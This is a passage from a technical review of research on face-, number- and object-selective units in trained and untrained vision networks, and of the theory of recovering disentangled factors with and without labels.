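Other categories are therefore a more useful baseline than chance. In one set of analyses, Baek and colleagues compared 465 face-selective units with 772 units selective for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. Random weights contain no concept of a horn, so these differences must come from how a random network responds to the visual properties of each class's pictures.

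Baek and colleagues found that the face-selective units did not come mainly from particular filters. There were an average of 250 such units across 256 filters, or about one per filter, although each filter has 169 positions. A filter that detected faces should have face-selective units at many of the positions where a face falls within its view. If "unit" means a whole filter, as it does in most of this report, the study does not show that random networks contain face-selective units.

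### Controls and a proposed mechanism

Baek and colleagues tested whether the units were responding only to parts of faces, such as an eye. Their test images included faces cut into patches and rearranged, and "texform" pictures, which keep a face's texture but destroy its overall layout. The units responded much more strongly to intact faces than to either kind of altered face, and no more strongly to the altered faces than to other objects. They also responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones.

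Baek and colleagues found that the units also responded more strongly to faces that had not been used to select them than to non-face pictures. This held for all four sets of faces they tested: 50 held-out faces from the original set, 16 from earlier monkey experiments, 50 from a public collection and 50 computer-generated faces. Changing the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of its usual value made little difference to the number of face-selective units or to their selectivity.

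To find what the units responded to most strongly, the researchers showed the network thousands of random light and dark blobs and added these together, giving more weight to the blobs that produced a stronger response. After 100 rounds of this, the pictures for face-selective units looked roughly like faces. On average, these pictures correlated better with the face photographs than the pictures for other units did.

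These controls are good evidence that the units respond to the layout of a whole face. They don't rule out a response to a coarse arrangement of light and dark, because scrambling or inverting a face also disrupts that arrangement. Baek and colleagues also report that some units kept their preference across a fairly wide range of sizes, positions and rotations, which suggests something more flexible than a fixed template.

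They then trained a simple classifier to tell faces from other pictures using the network's responses. It did nearly as well with only the 465 face-selective units as with all 43,264. Units with no preference for any class were much less useful, but units selective for other classes worked about as well as the face-selective ones. This is possible because a low response from a flower unit, for example, is a clue that the picture is not a flower. The classifier learned from people's labels which responses meant "face", so the random network held usable information about faces but did not detect them by itself.

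Their explanation starts from the observation that faces have a simple, consistent shape. They tested the network on the 1,000 ImageNet categories and found selective units for only 39, including gazanias, a daisy-like flower. For each category, they measured how tightly its pictures clustered in the network's responses:

silhouette index = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (the larger of *a* and *b*)

Here *a* is the average distance from a category's pictures to the centre of that category, and *b* is the average distance between the centres of different categories. The index is high when a category is compact and far from the others. Its correlation with the number of selective units was 0.59, and categories that scored below 0.036 had none. Baek and colleagues concluded that any object with a simple and distinctive shape can have selective units in a random network, so faces may not be a special case.

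This mechanism fits the objection about low-level differences quite well. It explains why some categories get units and most don't, without assuming that a random network represents those categories as concepts. The architecture explanation also applies to at most 39 of the 1,000 categories, because the other 961 had no selective units.

### Units for numbers of objects

The dispute over faces followed a similar one about numbers. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to name ImageNet objects and then showed it 336 pictures of between 1 and 30 dots. The pictures came in three styles to control for total dot area, spacing and shape. A unit counted as number-selective if the number of dots had a significant effect on its response (*p* < 0.01) and neither style nor its interaction with number did. Of the 37,632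 units in the last layer, counting positions separately, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further away. A small second network, trained on the responses of these units, correctly judged whether two pictures had the same number of dots 81% of the time.

No ImageNet label names a number of dots, so number looked like another unlabelled concept. Then Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) reported number-selective units without training in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. They made their untrained network by shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained AlexNet. This destroys the patterns in the filters but keeps the mix of large and small weights that training produced, so it is a slightly weaker test than drawing new weights at random.

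Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that Nasr and colleagues found number-selective units because they used too few pictures, only seven for each combination of number and style. When Zhang and Wu used 20, the share of number-selective units in an object-trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. With seven, a random network had a larger share than the trained one, 12.8%, which also fell quickly as they added pictures.

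Luck alone can't explain the 9.6%, since only about 1% of units with no preferences should pass. A better explanation is that the second half of the test, which requires that style have no significant effect, can miss slight effects of dot size or spacing when there are few pictures. More pictures make even slight effects significant, which disqualifies those units. The fall to zero therefore shows that no unit responded to number independently of style, but some may still have carried information about number.

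A network can pass the test, though. When Zhang and Wu trained a network to name the number of dots, 68.4% of its units were number-selective, and about 60% still were with 100 pictures per combination. That network was trained with human-made labels for number, but its accuracy still fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the dots varied 50% more in size.

Later work has not settled how much training contributes to number sense. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* treats the number units in trained and untrained networks as a sign that number sense depends on inherent mechanisms. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* reports that groups of units represent the number of objects in real scenes differently in trained and untrained AlexNets, and attributes the difference to experience with pictures. Separating objects from a cluttered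 background is harder than separating dots from a blank one, so random weights would plausibly do better with dots.

### A stricter test of untrained networks

In the preprint *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) tested 35 trained networks and 20 untrained ones. The untrained networks were five random versions each of AlexNet, two sizes of ResNet, and a vision transformer, which is not a convolutional network. The trained networks varied in design, training data and training target.

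The researchers used pictures from a standard brain-scanning test for locating regions that respond to faces, bodies or scenes. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other five classes, with a *t*-value above 7 in each comparison. A *t*-value is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. They then checked the selected units on a separate set of 80 faces, 80 bodies, 80 scenes and 80 objects.

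In all the trained networks, the selected units preferred the right category in the new pictures. Dipani and Ratan Murty report that none of the untrained networks met the criterion "across faces, bodies, and scenes". When they lowered the threshold to 3, they found selective units in untrained networks, but those units did not consistently keep their preference in the new pictures. They concluded that training is essential for category selectivity.

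The result at the strict threshold is a little less clear than it sounds, because the methods section states only that several of the untrained networks had no units above that threshold. Some may therefore have had units for one or two of the categories but not all three.

The thresholds of the two studies are far apart:

| | Baek and colleagues | Dipani and Ratan Murty |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 100 AlexNets | 20, of four designs |
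| Pictures of faces used to select units | 200 | 288 |
| Threshold | *p* < 0.001 | *t* > 7 (*p* < 0.00000000001) |
| Smallest difference that passes, in standard deviations | About 0.34 | About 0.58 |
| Chance that a face activates the unit more than another picture, at the threshold | About 60% | About 66% |

The last two rows are approximations based on the assumption that responses follow a bell curve. They apply to a comparison between two classes of equal size.

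The two studies mostly tested different claims, and both can be true. Baek and colleagues claimed that random networks have more units with some preference for faces than chance would produce. Dipani and Ratan Murty don't refute this, since they also found such units at their lower threshold, which is slightly looser than the one Baek and colleagues used. They tested whether random networks have units with a strong preference, as trained networks do, and found that they generally don't.

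The studies conflict over whether the preference holds for new pictures. Baek and colleagues found that it held for four new sets of faces. But they describe no new non-face pictures to go with the three sets from other sources, so differences in lighting or background might have contributed to this result. This objection doesn't apply to the 50 held-out faces from the original set, or to the classifier, which they tested on held-out pictures of faces and other objects. Dipani and Ratan Murty used new pictures of every category from one collection, which is a better test. Most likely, the weak preferences in random networks carry over to similar pictures but are unreliable for different ones.

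This problem also affects trained units, but less severely. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that the units selected in the same trained network varied greatly with the set of test pictures used, and that their responses to individual pictures differed from those of the matching human brain regions. A unit in a trained network can therefore pass a strict test for faces and still respond to cues that only partly match what people mean by a face.

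### Training without faces

Another way to test whether experience with a concept is necessary is to train a network normally but remove the concept from its pictures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, did this with ImageNet. They used face-detection software to remove photographs with faces, then had two people check the rest and removed every picture in which either person saw a face. They also dropped categories with fewer than 640 pictures left. They then trained an AlexNet to name the remaining 736 categories, using 662,619 pictures, about half the original collection.

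The checkers looked for the faces of humans and other primates, and for cartoons and objects with human-like features. Xu and colleagues don't describe removing the faces of dogs, cats or other animals. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, and dog faces have two eyes above a nose and mouth, like human faces. The 2015 study of an AlexNet-style network had found a unit that responded to people, lions and a cat. Although Xu's network was trained without human faces, its training images probably included many animal faces.

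To test the trained network, Xu and colleagues kept its convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top to sort pictures into 204 kinds of object and one category for faces. In a separate test, they trained a classifier to tell 133 people apart. They compared the results with a standard AlexNet:

| | Trained without faces | Standard AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 662,619 | 1,281,167 |
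| Faces sorted correctly | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Average over all 205 categories | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| Telling 133 people apart | 69.3% | 65.9% |
| Face-selective filters, of 256 | 2 | 4 |
| Average response to faces ÷ response to next-best category | 1.29 | 3.63 |

Removing faces from the training pictures more than doubled the error rate on faces, from 6.1% to 13.5%. The standard network had nearly twice as many training pictures, but this probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because the two networks performed almost equally well across all the categories. The network trained without faces was slightly better at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues suggest that it spread its representations of faces among those of other objects, which made a face harder to recognise as a face but made individuals easier to distinguish.

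These accuracies measure how useful the features are, since the new classifiers learned from labelled faces. Xu and colleagues also looked for face-selective filters. Unlike Baek and colleagues, they tested whole filters, averaging each filter's response over all positions and then over the pictures in each category. They counted a filter as face-selective if its average response was highest for faces and the difference from the second-highest category was statistically significant.

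Two filters qualified. Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two qualifying filters. The filters also responded more to faces than to tools in another set of pictures.

One or two filters is about as many as would favour faces if the 256 filters had divided their favourites evenly among the 205 categories, which would give 1.25 filters per category. The preference was also weak, as the filters responded only 29% more to faces than to the next category. On a measure that equals 1 when a filter responds equally to everything, these filters averaged 0.71 and the standard network's face filters averaged 0.25. Upright faces produced a stronger response than inverted ones in the standard network, but the difference was not significant in the network trained without faces.

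Xu and colleagues think that features learned from other objects can also respond to faces. This is plausible, but they don't report testing a random network the same way, so it isn't clear how much of the weak preference came from training. The 2011 YouTube study had that control and used no labels. After training without the frames in which software detected faces, the network's best unit was still more accurate on faces than the best unit in a random network. In both studies, networks trained without human faces had some units that favoured faces, but networks trained with them had much better ones.

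### Why later face labels weaken the evidence

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, addressed the problem of animal faces. In one experiment, they trained five network designs on a collection of 256 kinds of object, once with people removed and again with animals removed as well. But before examining the networks, they used labelled pictures to train the last layer to tell faces from objects, keeping the earlier layers fixed.

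Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ImageNet-trained networks, using 12,880 pictures of faces and 12,658 of objects in the second stage. The networks then sorted new pictures with over 97% accuracy. They were less accurate on inverted faces, and classified 13% to 20% of pictures of face-like objects as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. Zhao and colleagues take these human-like errors as evidence that face processing can emerge from object recognition. But the second stage used human-made face labels, so the errors can't show what would have formed without them.

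Zhao and colleagues measured the units that feed into the last layer. The second stage left those units unchanged, so their responses must come from the original training. However, they identified "face units" by correlating each unit's activity with the network's correct answers after the second stage, at a threshold of *p* < 0.05. Between 10% and 20% of units passed, whereas about 5% of unrelated units would pass by chance. Passing this test doesn't establish that a unit preferred faces to every other category.

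The ImageNet experiment also has a problem, because its networks may have seen faces. Zhao and colleagues describe the standard ImageNet-trained networks as having no experience of human faces, because ImageNet's curators had blurred them. Xu and colleagues used a standard network from the same software library as their example of a network that had seen faces. The 2021 count found faces in 17% of ImageNet pictures, which suggests that Xu and colleagues were right unless the networks were trained on the blurred version.

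The experiment without animals avoids that problem. Removing animals lowered the average accuracy on faces versus objects by about 3 percentage points and slightly weakened the human-like errors. So features learned from objects alone are enough for a classifier to learn about faces quickly. This result shows how easily a network can learn a face label, but it doesn't show whether the network had a face detector before it was given the label.

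### No face labels, no faces, no training

These studies support three conclusions that are easy to confuse, and the evidence for them is not equally strong.

It is fairly clear that a network needs no face labels to form face-selective units. Xu and colleagues tested a standard AlexNet trained with 1,000 labels, none of which was "face". Four of its filters were face-selective, and one responded more than six times as strongly to faces as to any other category. However, the labels were all human-made, and some, such as those for clothing, carry information about faces.

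The claim that a network needs no faces in its training pictures has much weaker support. If true, it would count against even the broad version of the label explanation, because the label "clothing" can't carry information about faces when no picture of clothing contains one. But Xu and colleagues found only weak preferences for faces, and the dog labels may have taught their network about dogs' faces. No one has yet run their test of individual filters on a network trained without any animal faces or labels.

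Slight preferences for faces in units at particular positions don't require training, but Dipani and Ratan Murty's results suggest that the stronger selectivity in trained networks does.

Baek and colleagues also trained their networks on three versions of ImageNet. They measured a unit's selectivity as the difference between its average responses to faces and to other objects, divided by the typical spread of its responses. Compared with random networks, average selectivity fell after training on 500 categories without recognisable faces and after training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but no face label. It rose after training on ImageNet with an added set of face pictures. The number of face-selective units fell in all three cases.

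Baek and colleagues found that ordinary training reduced selectivity, which seems to conflict with Dipani and Ratan Murty's finding of strong selectivity only in trained networks. The results may differ because the two studies measured selectivity differently. Baek and colleagues averaged over every unit that passed a loose threshold, and that average can fall even if a few units become very selective.

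The increase after adding faces could have come from the label or from the faces themselves. The third version of ImageNet had 1,001 categories instead of 1,000, so the faces apparently had their own category. It also had more faces, and they came from the same set of pictures that Baek and colleagues used to find the units. Baek and colleagues could have isolated the label's effect by adding the same faces but scattering them among the existing categories.

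## What theory says about learning concepts without labels, 2019 to 2026

The experiments described so far could not remove the labels without also changing the task. Theorists have instead asked which concepts a training method could, in principle, recover from pictures.

The theory treats each picture as the product of a few factors, such as an object's size, position and colour. Some process turns the factors into pixels, and the network has to recover the factors from the pixels. A representation is disentangled if each unit follows only one factor. If "size of the bed" is a factor, the unit that follows only that factor is an idealised concept detector.

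### Why pictures alone leave a tie

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled pictures without further assumptions. In the simplest case, a rotation mixes the underlying factors into new variables that account for the same pictures equally well.

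Suppose that every picture depends on two independent factors, the size of a bed (*b*) and the brightness of a lamp (*l*). Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example with car and tree units:

*p* = (*b* + *l*)/√2 and *q* = (*l* − *b*)/√2

Both *p* and *q* have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (variance of *l* − variance of *b*)/2 = 0, which for bell curves of this kind means they are independent. So *p* and *q* have the same distribution as *b* and *l*. They also contain the same information, since *b* = (*p* − *q*)/√2 and *l* = (*p* + *q*)/√2.

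Suppose one program draws pictures from *b* and *l*, while another starts from *p* and *q*, uses them to work out the bed and the lamp, and then draws those. The two programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A training method that receives only the pictures must give the same answer about which variables each program started from, so it is wrong about at least one of them. People find *b* and *l* more natural, but the pictures provide no evidence for choosing them over *p* and *q*.

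The theorem states that for any two or more independent factors that each vary continuously, infinitely many transformations mix every factor into every new quantity and still leave the distribution unchanged. This holds even if the factors don't follow bell curves. If *b* and *l* were spread evenly over a square, one could convert each to a bell curve, rotate, and then convert the results back to an even spread over the square. Rotating the square directly would turn it into a diamond, so the change would be detectable.

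This result is narrower than the claim that concepts require labels. It concerns methods that must work for any process, and Locatello and colleagues point out that real images may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. For example, a classical technique called independent component analysis can recover factors that combine linearly and don't follow bell curves. The proof also assumes that the pictures arrive one at a time, with no information about which belong together. It doesn't directly cover yes-or-no factors, such as whether an airplane is present.

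A network with units for *p* and *q* still has all the information about beds, but none of its units is a good bed detector, as in the rotation experiment on AlexNet.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a picture from a few noisy numbers. They added penalties meant to keep those numbers independent. They tried six existing methods at six penalty strengths on seven sets of simple pictures, with 50 random starts for each combination. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start.

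Some networks therefore scored much better than others trained in the same way, but the researchers found no reliable way to tell which without using labels. When they chose settings using one label-based score on one set of pictures, then tested them with a different score on a different set, those settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones only 54.9% of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that what counts as disentangled can differ from one score to another.

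### How a label breaks the tie

A label can provide a reason to prefer *b* over *p* that the pictures alone could not. Suppose a person labels each picture "big bed" or "small bed" according to whether *b* is above zero. A unit that follows *b* predicts the label perfectly. A unit that follows *p* is right only 75% of the time, because its axis is 45 degrees from the bed axis and the two have opposite signs in a quarter (45/180) of the pictures.

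But the label doesn't give the network a reason to put *b* in one unit. If a layer has units for *p* and *q*, the next layer can subtract one from the other and predict the label just as well. The label singles out a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. It also doesn't constrain the remaining factors. If the pictures had a third factor, such as the width of a window, the network could still mix the lamp and the window freely.

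The tie-breaker doesn't have to come from a person. If a video's soundtrack depended on *b* and not on *l*, training a network to predict the sound would likewise favor *b*. So the theorem supports the view that a network needs something beyond separate pictures, and human labels are only one candidate.

Scene labels depend on several objects. If people called a picture a bedroom whenever *b* + *l* was above zero, the best single predictor would be the mixture *p*. A bed unit would be right only 75% of the time, so this label would favour the mixture over the object. Adding a second label that depended on *l* − *b* would force the network to retain information about both objects, but would still not favour separate units for them.

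The outcome changes if people use "bedroom" only when *b* and *l* are both above zero. The label then has two boundaries, one at the bed's threshold and one at the lamp's. Separate thresholds on *b* and *l* can reproduce the label exactly, which is impossible with separate thresholds on *p* and *q*. A single label can therefore favour detectors for both objects, even though it names neither. Real scene labels probably fall between a checklist and a weighted total, since people still call a room a bedroom when no lamp is visible. Zhou and colleagues argued in 2014 that scene classification should produce object detectors, and their argument seems to depend on the labels being fairly close to a checklist.

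Training on many labels also helps. Johnston and Fusi argued in 2023 that networks trained on several tasks at once naturally form "abstract" representations, in which a simple readout for one factor keeps working when the other factors take new values. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) tested this in recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. The researchers divided the range of the factors into four quadrants, fitted a linear readout on three and tested it on the fourth. Across five networks, the median *r*² was 0.96 on the unseen quadrant, compared with 0.97 on familiar ones, and the gap shrank as the number of tasks grew.

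That is good evidence that many tasks can produce a clean direction for each factor. It doesn't show that a single unit represents each factor, because a linear readout works equally well on a rotated layer.

### Recovering factors from pairs of pictures

Contrastive training adds information that the impossibility theorem leaves out, namely which pictures belong together. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, worked out when this is enough. Their main theorem assumes the following:

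- Each picture could have come from only one set of factor values.
- The factors are spread evenly over a sphere (in many dimensions).
- The two pictures in a pair have nearby factors, with small changes equally likely in every direction.
- The network can represent this pattern of nearness, and training reaches the best possible result with an unlimited number of unrelated pictures for comparison.

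Under these conditions, the network recovers the factors up to a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a change of scale. The network minimises its error by making its own similarities match the true ones, so it must preserve the angle between any two sets of factors. Only rotating or reflecting the whole sphere preserves all these angles. The network therefore learns the correct geometry, but its axes need not line up with the individual factors.

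So this kind of contrastive training brings back the original problem in a milder form. The network represents the right factors, but a single unit may track a mixture of the bed and the lamp.

Zimmermann and colleagues also proved a stronger result for factors that fill a box or another convex shape. Here the network recovers each factor separately, up to order, sign and scale, if nearness in the pairs follows a measure other than straight-line distance and the training method uses that same measure. Suppose the measure adds up the changes in each factor. If only the bed changes, by 1, the total is 1. After a 45-degree turn, the same change becomes 0.71 in each of two quantities, and the total is 1.41. Straight-line distance is 1 in both cases, so a method based on it can't detect the turn.

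This condition is plausible because few things usually change between one video frame and the next. Zimmermann and colleagues tested it on the outlines of pedestrians in driving videos, pairing frames about 0.05 seconds apart. They matched each output of the network to a factor and averaged the correlations. The average was 77.1% when they assumed a few larger changes and 58.3% when they assumed small changes in all directions.

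They also trained networks on 250,000 computer-drawn pictures of an object under a spotlight, with ten known factors:

| How pairs were made | Shape of the network's output | Factors predicted by a linear readout (*R*²) | One output matched to each factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the factors | Box | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Small changes to the factors | Unbounded | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Small changes to the factors | Sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
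| Ordinary alterations of the picture | Sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

The top two rows show the difference between a direction and a unit. Both networks learned from the same pairs without labels and contain almost the same information, but only the one with a box-shaped output gives each factor its own unit. The shape of the output alone caused this difference, presumably because a rotated box no longer fits within the original box's sides.

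The bottom row is the closest to what people do with photographs, and it has the lowest linear readout score. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the changes the theory assumes and those ordinary alterations make. For instance, training on recoloured pictures rewards the network for ignoring colour, and three of the ten factors are colours. But part of the drop comes from the sphere, since the score was already down to 65.7% without the alterations.

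### Recovering factors from labels

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved a similar result for ordinary supervised training. They assumed that each class has a centre on the sphere of factors and that pictures of that class cluster around it. There must be many centres, spread out in every direction. As before, each picture must have a unique set of factors, and training must reach the lowest possible loss.

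The network then recovers the factors up to a linear map. This is a looser sense of "recover" than a rotation because a linear map can also stretch and skew the axes. But it covers all the factors, including ones that no label names:

| Result | Training signal | Factors recovered up to |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, sphere | Pairs of related pictures | Rotation or reflection, and scale |
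| Zimmermann and colleagues, box | Pairs that reveal the axes | Order, sign and scale |
| Reizinger and colleagues | Class labels | Any linear map |

The theorem doesn't require the classes to mean anything to people. Reizinger and colleagues first proved a version in which every training picture is its own class, labeled only by a number that its altered copies share. Human labels are a special case of the same mathematics. In simulations with known factors, training with human-style class labels recovered the factors better than training with picture numbers in all but one setting, so human labels may still be more efficient.

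The condition about the centres limits what the theorem guarantees for unlabelled concepts. If a factor had the same average value in every class, it would be useless for telling the classes apart, and the best possible network could discard it. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for a concept that is equally common in every class. It is a precise form of the broad label explanation, which covers cases such as airplanes and the label "airfield".

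Recovery was nearly perfect in the simulations with 5 factors and 100 classes (*R*² of 99.8%). *R*² fell to 82.1% with 20 factors and to 65.5% when the pictures in each class were very similar.

Reizinger and colleagues then trained networks to name the category of simple objects, and tested what else a linear readout could find. On one set of pictures, the readout predicted the object's size with a correlation of 0.99 from the network, compared with 0.21 from the raw pixels. If size has nothing to do with category, the theorem can't explain this, because keeping information about size wouldn't help the network predict the labels. The experiment didn't include an untrained network for comparison, so the architecture may have been responsible.

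One study tested two classifiers trained on ImageNet and compared them with untrained networks. Linear readouts from the trained networks predicted most of the properties people marked in the photographs significantly better than chance, but a few properties, such as whether a picture was darker than usual, could also be read from the untrained networks.

### Why a factor might land on one unit

Something other than the labels must favour single units. The most likely candidate is the non-linear step already mentioned for AlexNet, which replaces negative values with zero in each unit separately. If a bed unit is at 1 and a lamp unit is at −1, this step gives 1 and 0. But if the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the values become 0 and −1.41, the step turns both into 0, and the bed signal disappears. A rotation before this step can therefore cause information to be lost, unlike the earlier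 rotation of AlexNet's finished layer.

That makes individual units special without explaining why concepts should line up with them. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proposed that when units' activity can't be negative and is penalized, mixing independent factors in one unit takes more activity than giving each factor its own unit.

Suppose two independent factors, *b* and *l*, are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and energy is each unit's average squared activation, summed over the units. A unit that represents one factor needs an offset of 1 to avoid going below zero. Its energy is the variance plus the squared offset, or 1/3 + 1, so two units, one for each factor, use 2.67. A unit that mixes the factors as (*b* + *l*)/√2 can fall as low as −1.41, so it needs an offset of 1.41, and its energy is 1/3 + 2. Two mixed units therefore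 use 4.67, which is 75% more energy for the same information.

Whittington and colleagues proved that representing factors in separate units uses the least energy when each unit is a linear function of the factors. They had first published the theorem without that restriction, but it was false and they later corrected it. In their counterexample, one unit represents the positive values of a quantity and another represents the negative values, so neither needs an offset. This uses half the energy of the best linear arrangement, even though every unit mixes two factors.

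The counterexample matters because units that cut off at zero naturally split quantities in this way. The energy in the counterexample is the average of *b*² + *l*², which is the same whether the units follow the original factors or rotated ones. So if a network has enough units to split every quantity in two, the energy argument gives no reason to favor the original factors.

For ordinary networks, the evidence comes from simulations. Whittington and colleagues trained small networks with non-negative units and penalties on both activity and weights. The units separated the factors both in networks that predicted a target and in autoencoders that had no labels. In the simplest networks, removing any one of the constraints produced units that mixed factors. When the data were a non-linear function of the factors, only the later layers separated them. This resembles the place-naming network,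 where most whole-object units were near the output. But penalties on activity are uncommon in practice, so it isn't clear how much of this applies to AlexNet and its successors.

The argument also depends on factors varying independently. In a simulated navigation task, different units represented location and objects when the objects' positions varied, but the same units represented both when the objects were always in the same places. A separate pillow unit would be of little use to a network trained on photographs in which pillows appear only on beds.

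### Single factors in monkey neurons

Similar single-factor responses may exist in the brain. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2020) compared single neurons in a face patch, a region of the monkey brain that responds strongly to faces, with units that a network had learned without labels. According to Whittington and colleagues, single units from such a model predict the activity of single neurons, which implies that the neurons are also disentangled.

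This is evidence against the need for labels, since nobody gave the monkeys category labels for the faces they grew up with. But it only partly shows how the alignment arises. A monkey also has rewards, a lifetime of moving images and an evolved brain, any of which could explain the alignment. Disentanglement scores in the 12,000-network study depended heavily on the random start, so a good match in some networks wouldn't show that training without labels reliably produces one. Whittington and colleagues also list many reports of neurons that respond to mixtures of factors.

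### Predictions, and where real images break the assumptions

If these results hold in practice, networks trained without labels should do better on tests that allow any combination of units than on tests that score each unit separately. A low count of detectors in a contrastive network could mean only that its individual units don't line up with the concepts, which combinations of units may still represent. The theorems also imply that changing the activation function or the penalties should change the number of detectors even if the labels stay the same. Replacing human labels with an arbitrary but demanding classification task should eliminate fewer detectors than we would expect if human labels caused them to form.

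These are predictions about ideal networks, though. The recovery theorems describe the best possible result of training, but not how a network reaches it. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) addresses this gap by seeking exact solutions for how abstraction develops during learning. The theorems also assume the network has as many outputs as there are factors. Real networks may have to represent far more concepts than they have units, in which case not every concept can have its own unit.

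Photographs also violate the assumptions in ways that are hard to fix. A table can completely hide a chair, so different scenes can produce the same picture. Beds and lamps don't vary independently, and the number of objects changes from one photograph to the next, which a fixed list of factors can't describe. Nobody can measure how much these violations matter because, as Zimmermann and colleagues note, the true factors behind natural images are inaccessible. Reizinger and colleagues likewise say the properties they tested on ImageNet are probably not the true factors.

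The physical process that produces a photograph may have no factor for "airplane". It involves surfaces, light and a lens, and a network could recover all of these perfectly without grouping certain surfaces together as an airplane.

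## Self-supervised and labelled vision networks compared, 2020 to 2026

In 2017, Bau and colleagues found few object detectors in networks trained without labels, but the self-supervised methods of the time were weak. Researchers usually judge such a method by freezing the trained network and fitting a linear classifier to its features, using ImageNet's labels. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) lists the reported accuracies of many methods that used the same 50-layer ResNet. MoCo v1, an early contrastive method, reached 60.6%, and DINO, a later self-supervised method, reached 75.3%. If the newer networks also had few detectors, poor training would be a less likely explanation.

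### How contrastive training works

Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, used SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. Each training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of pictures and make two altered copies of each. The program crops each copy at random, keeping between 8% and 100% of the picture. It also flips copies left to right half the time, shifts their colours, and sometimes removes the colour altogether.
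2. Run every copy through the network, which turns it into a list of numbers, and scale each list to length 1.
3. Measure the similarity of two copies by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the results. This gives 1 for identical lists and −1 for opposite ones.
4. Compute the loss for each copy, where *s* is its similarity to the other copy of the same picture and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are its similarities to copies of different pictures:

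   loss = −log[ e^*s* ÷ (e^*s* + e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + …) ]

5. Adjust the weights to lower the average loss.

Suppose the matching copy has a similarity of 0.9 and the copies of three other pictures have similarities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The loss is −log[2.46 ÷ (2.46 + 1.22 + 1.11 + 1)], or 0.86. If training lowers the other three similarities to −0.5 each, the loss falls to 0.55.

The formula doesn't refer to categories. It even pushes apart the outputs for two different photographs of airplanes, so it is a little surprising that the method produces an airplane unit. Cropping is a likely reason. One crop of an airliner may show the nose and the other the tail. To give both crops similar outputs, the network has to respond to something they share, which could be the airplane or just the sky behind it.

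The Barlow Twins method compares outputs instead of pictures. Its loss is lowest when each output has the same value for both copies of a picture and different outputs are uncorrelated. Rotating a set of outputs that fully meets both conditions would leave the loss unchanged, so nothing in the loss favours giving each concept its own unit. The same is true of the contrastive training on a sphere in the previous section.

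### People choose the alterations

People choose the alterations, and so choose which differences between pictures to train the network to ignore. Colour, for example, would be a poor choice if the network has to tell ripe fruit from unripe. The usual alterations don't include turning pictures upside down, so the network can treat upright and inverted faces differently.

These choices are not labels by the test proposed earlier, because a crop of a photograph would be the same whatever categories people used. But labels have presumably influenced the choices indirectly, because researchers usually judge self-supervised methods by their accuracy on ImageNet's labels and so keep the alterations that suit those labels. If the categories had been based on colour, for example, researchers might have chosen different alterations.

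### Counting detectors again

*UniMoCo* (2021) applied Network Dissection, the scoring method from the 2017 comparison, to 50-layer ResNets. UniMoCo is a contrastive method that can use labels for any share of the training pictures. A network trained with UniMoCo and no labels had more detectors in its last convolutional stage than an ordinary supervised network trained on all the labels.

The number of detectors in the UniMoCo networks still rose with the share of labelled pictures, and the network trained with every label had more than either the unlabelled one or the ordinary supervised one. Labels therefore increased the count when the training method stayed the same, but the effect of the method was large enough to outweigh having no labels.

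This comparison is close to the experiment needed to answer the causal question, and its result goes against the idea that detectors are scarce without labels. However, the 2017 shortage was specifically of object detectors, and this count includes every type, so the higher total could consist partly of texture detectors. The total also counts ten units for the same concept as ten detectors, whereas Bau and colleagues ranked networks by the number of distinct concepts.

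### Units for faces, bodies, scenes and words

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet on ImageNet's photographs with Barlow Twins. They then looked for category-selective units in the network with a procedure that neuroscientists use to find face and scene regions in the brain.

They showed the network 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures. They counted each position in a convolutional layer as a separate unit. They classed a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other class, after correcting for the number of units tested. They found body, scene and word units in the same way.

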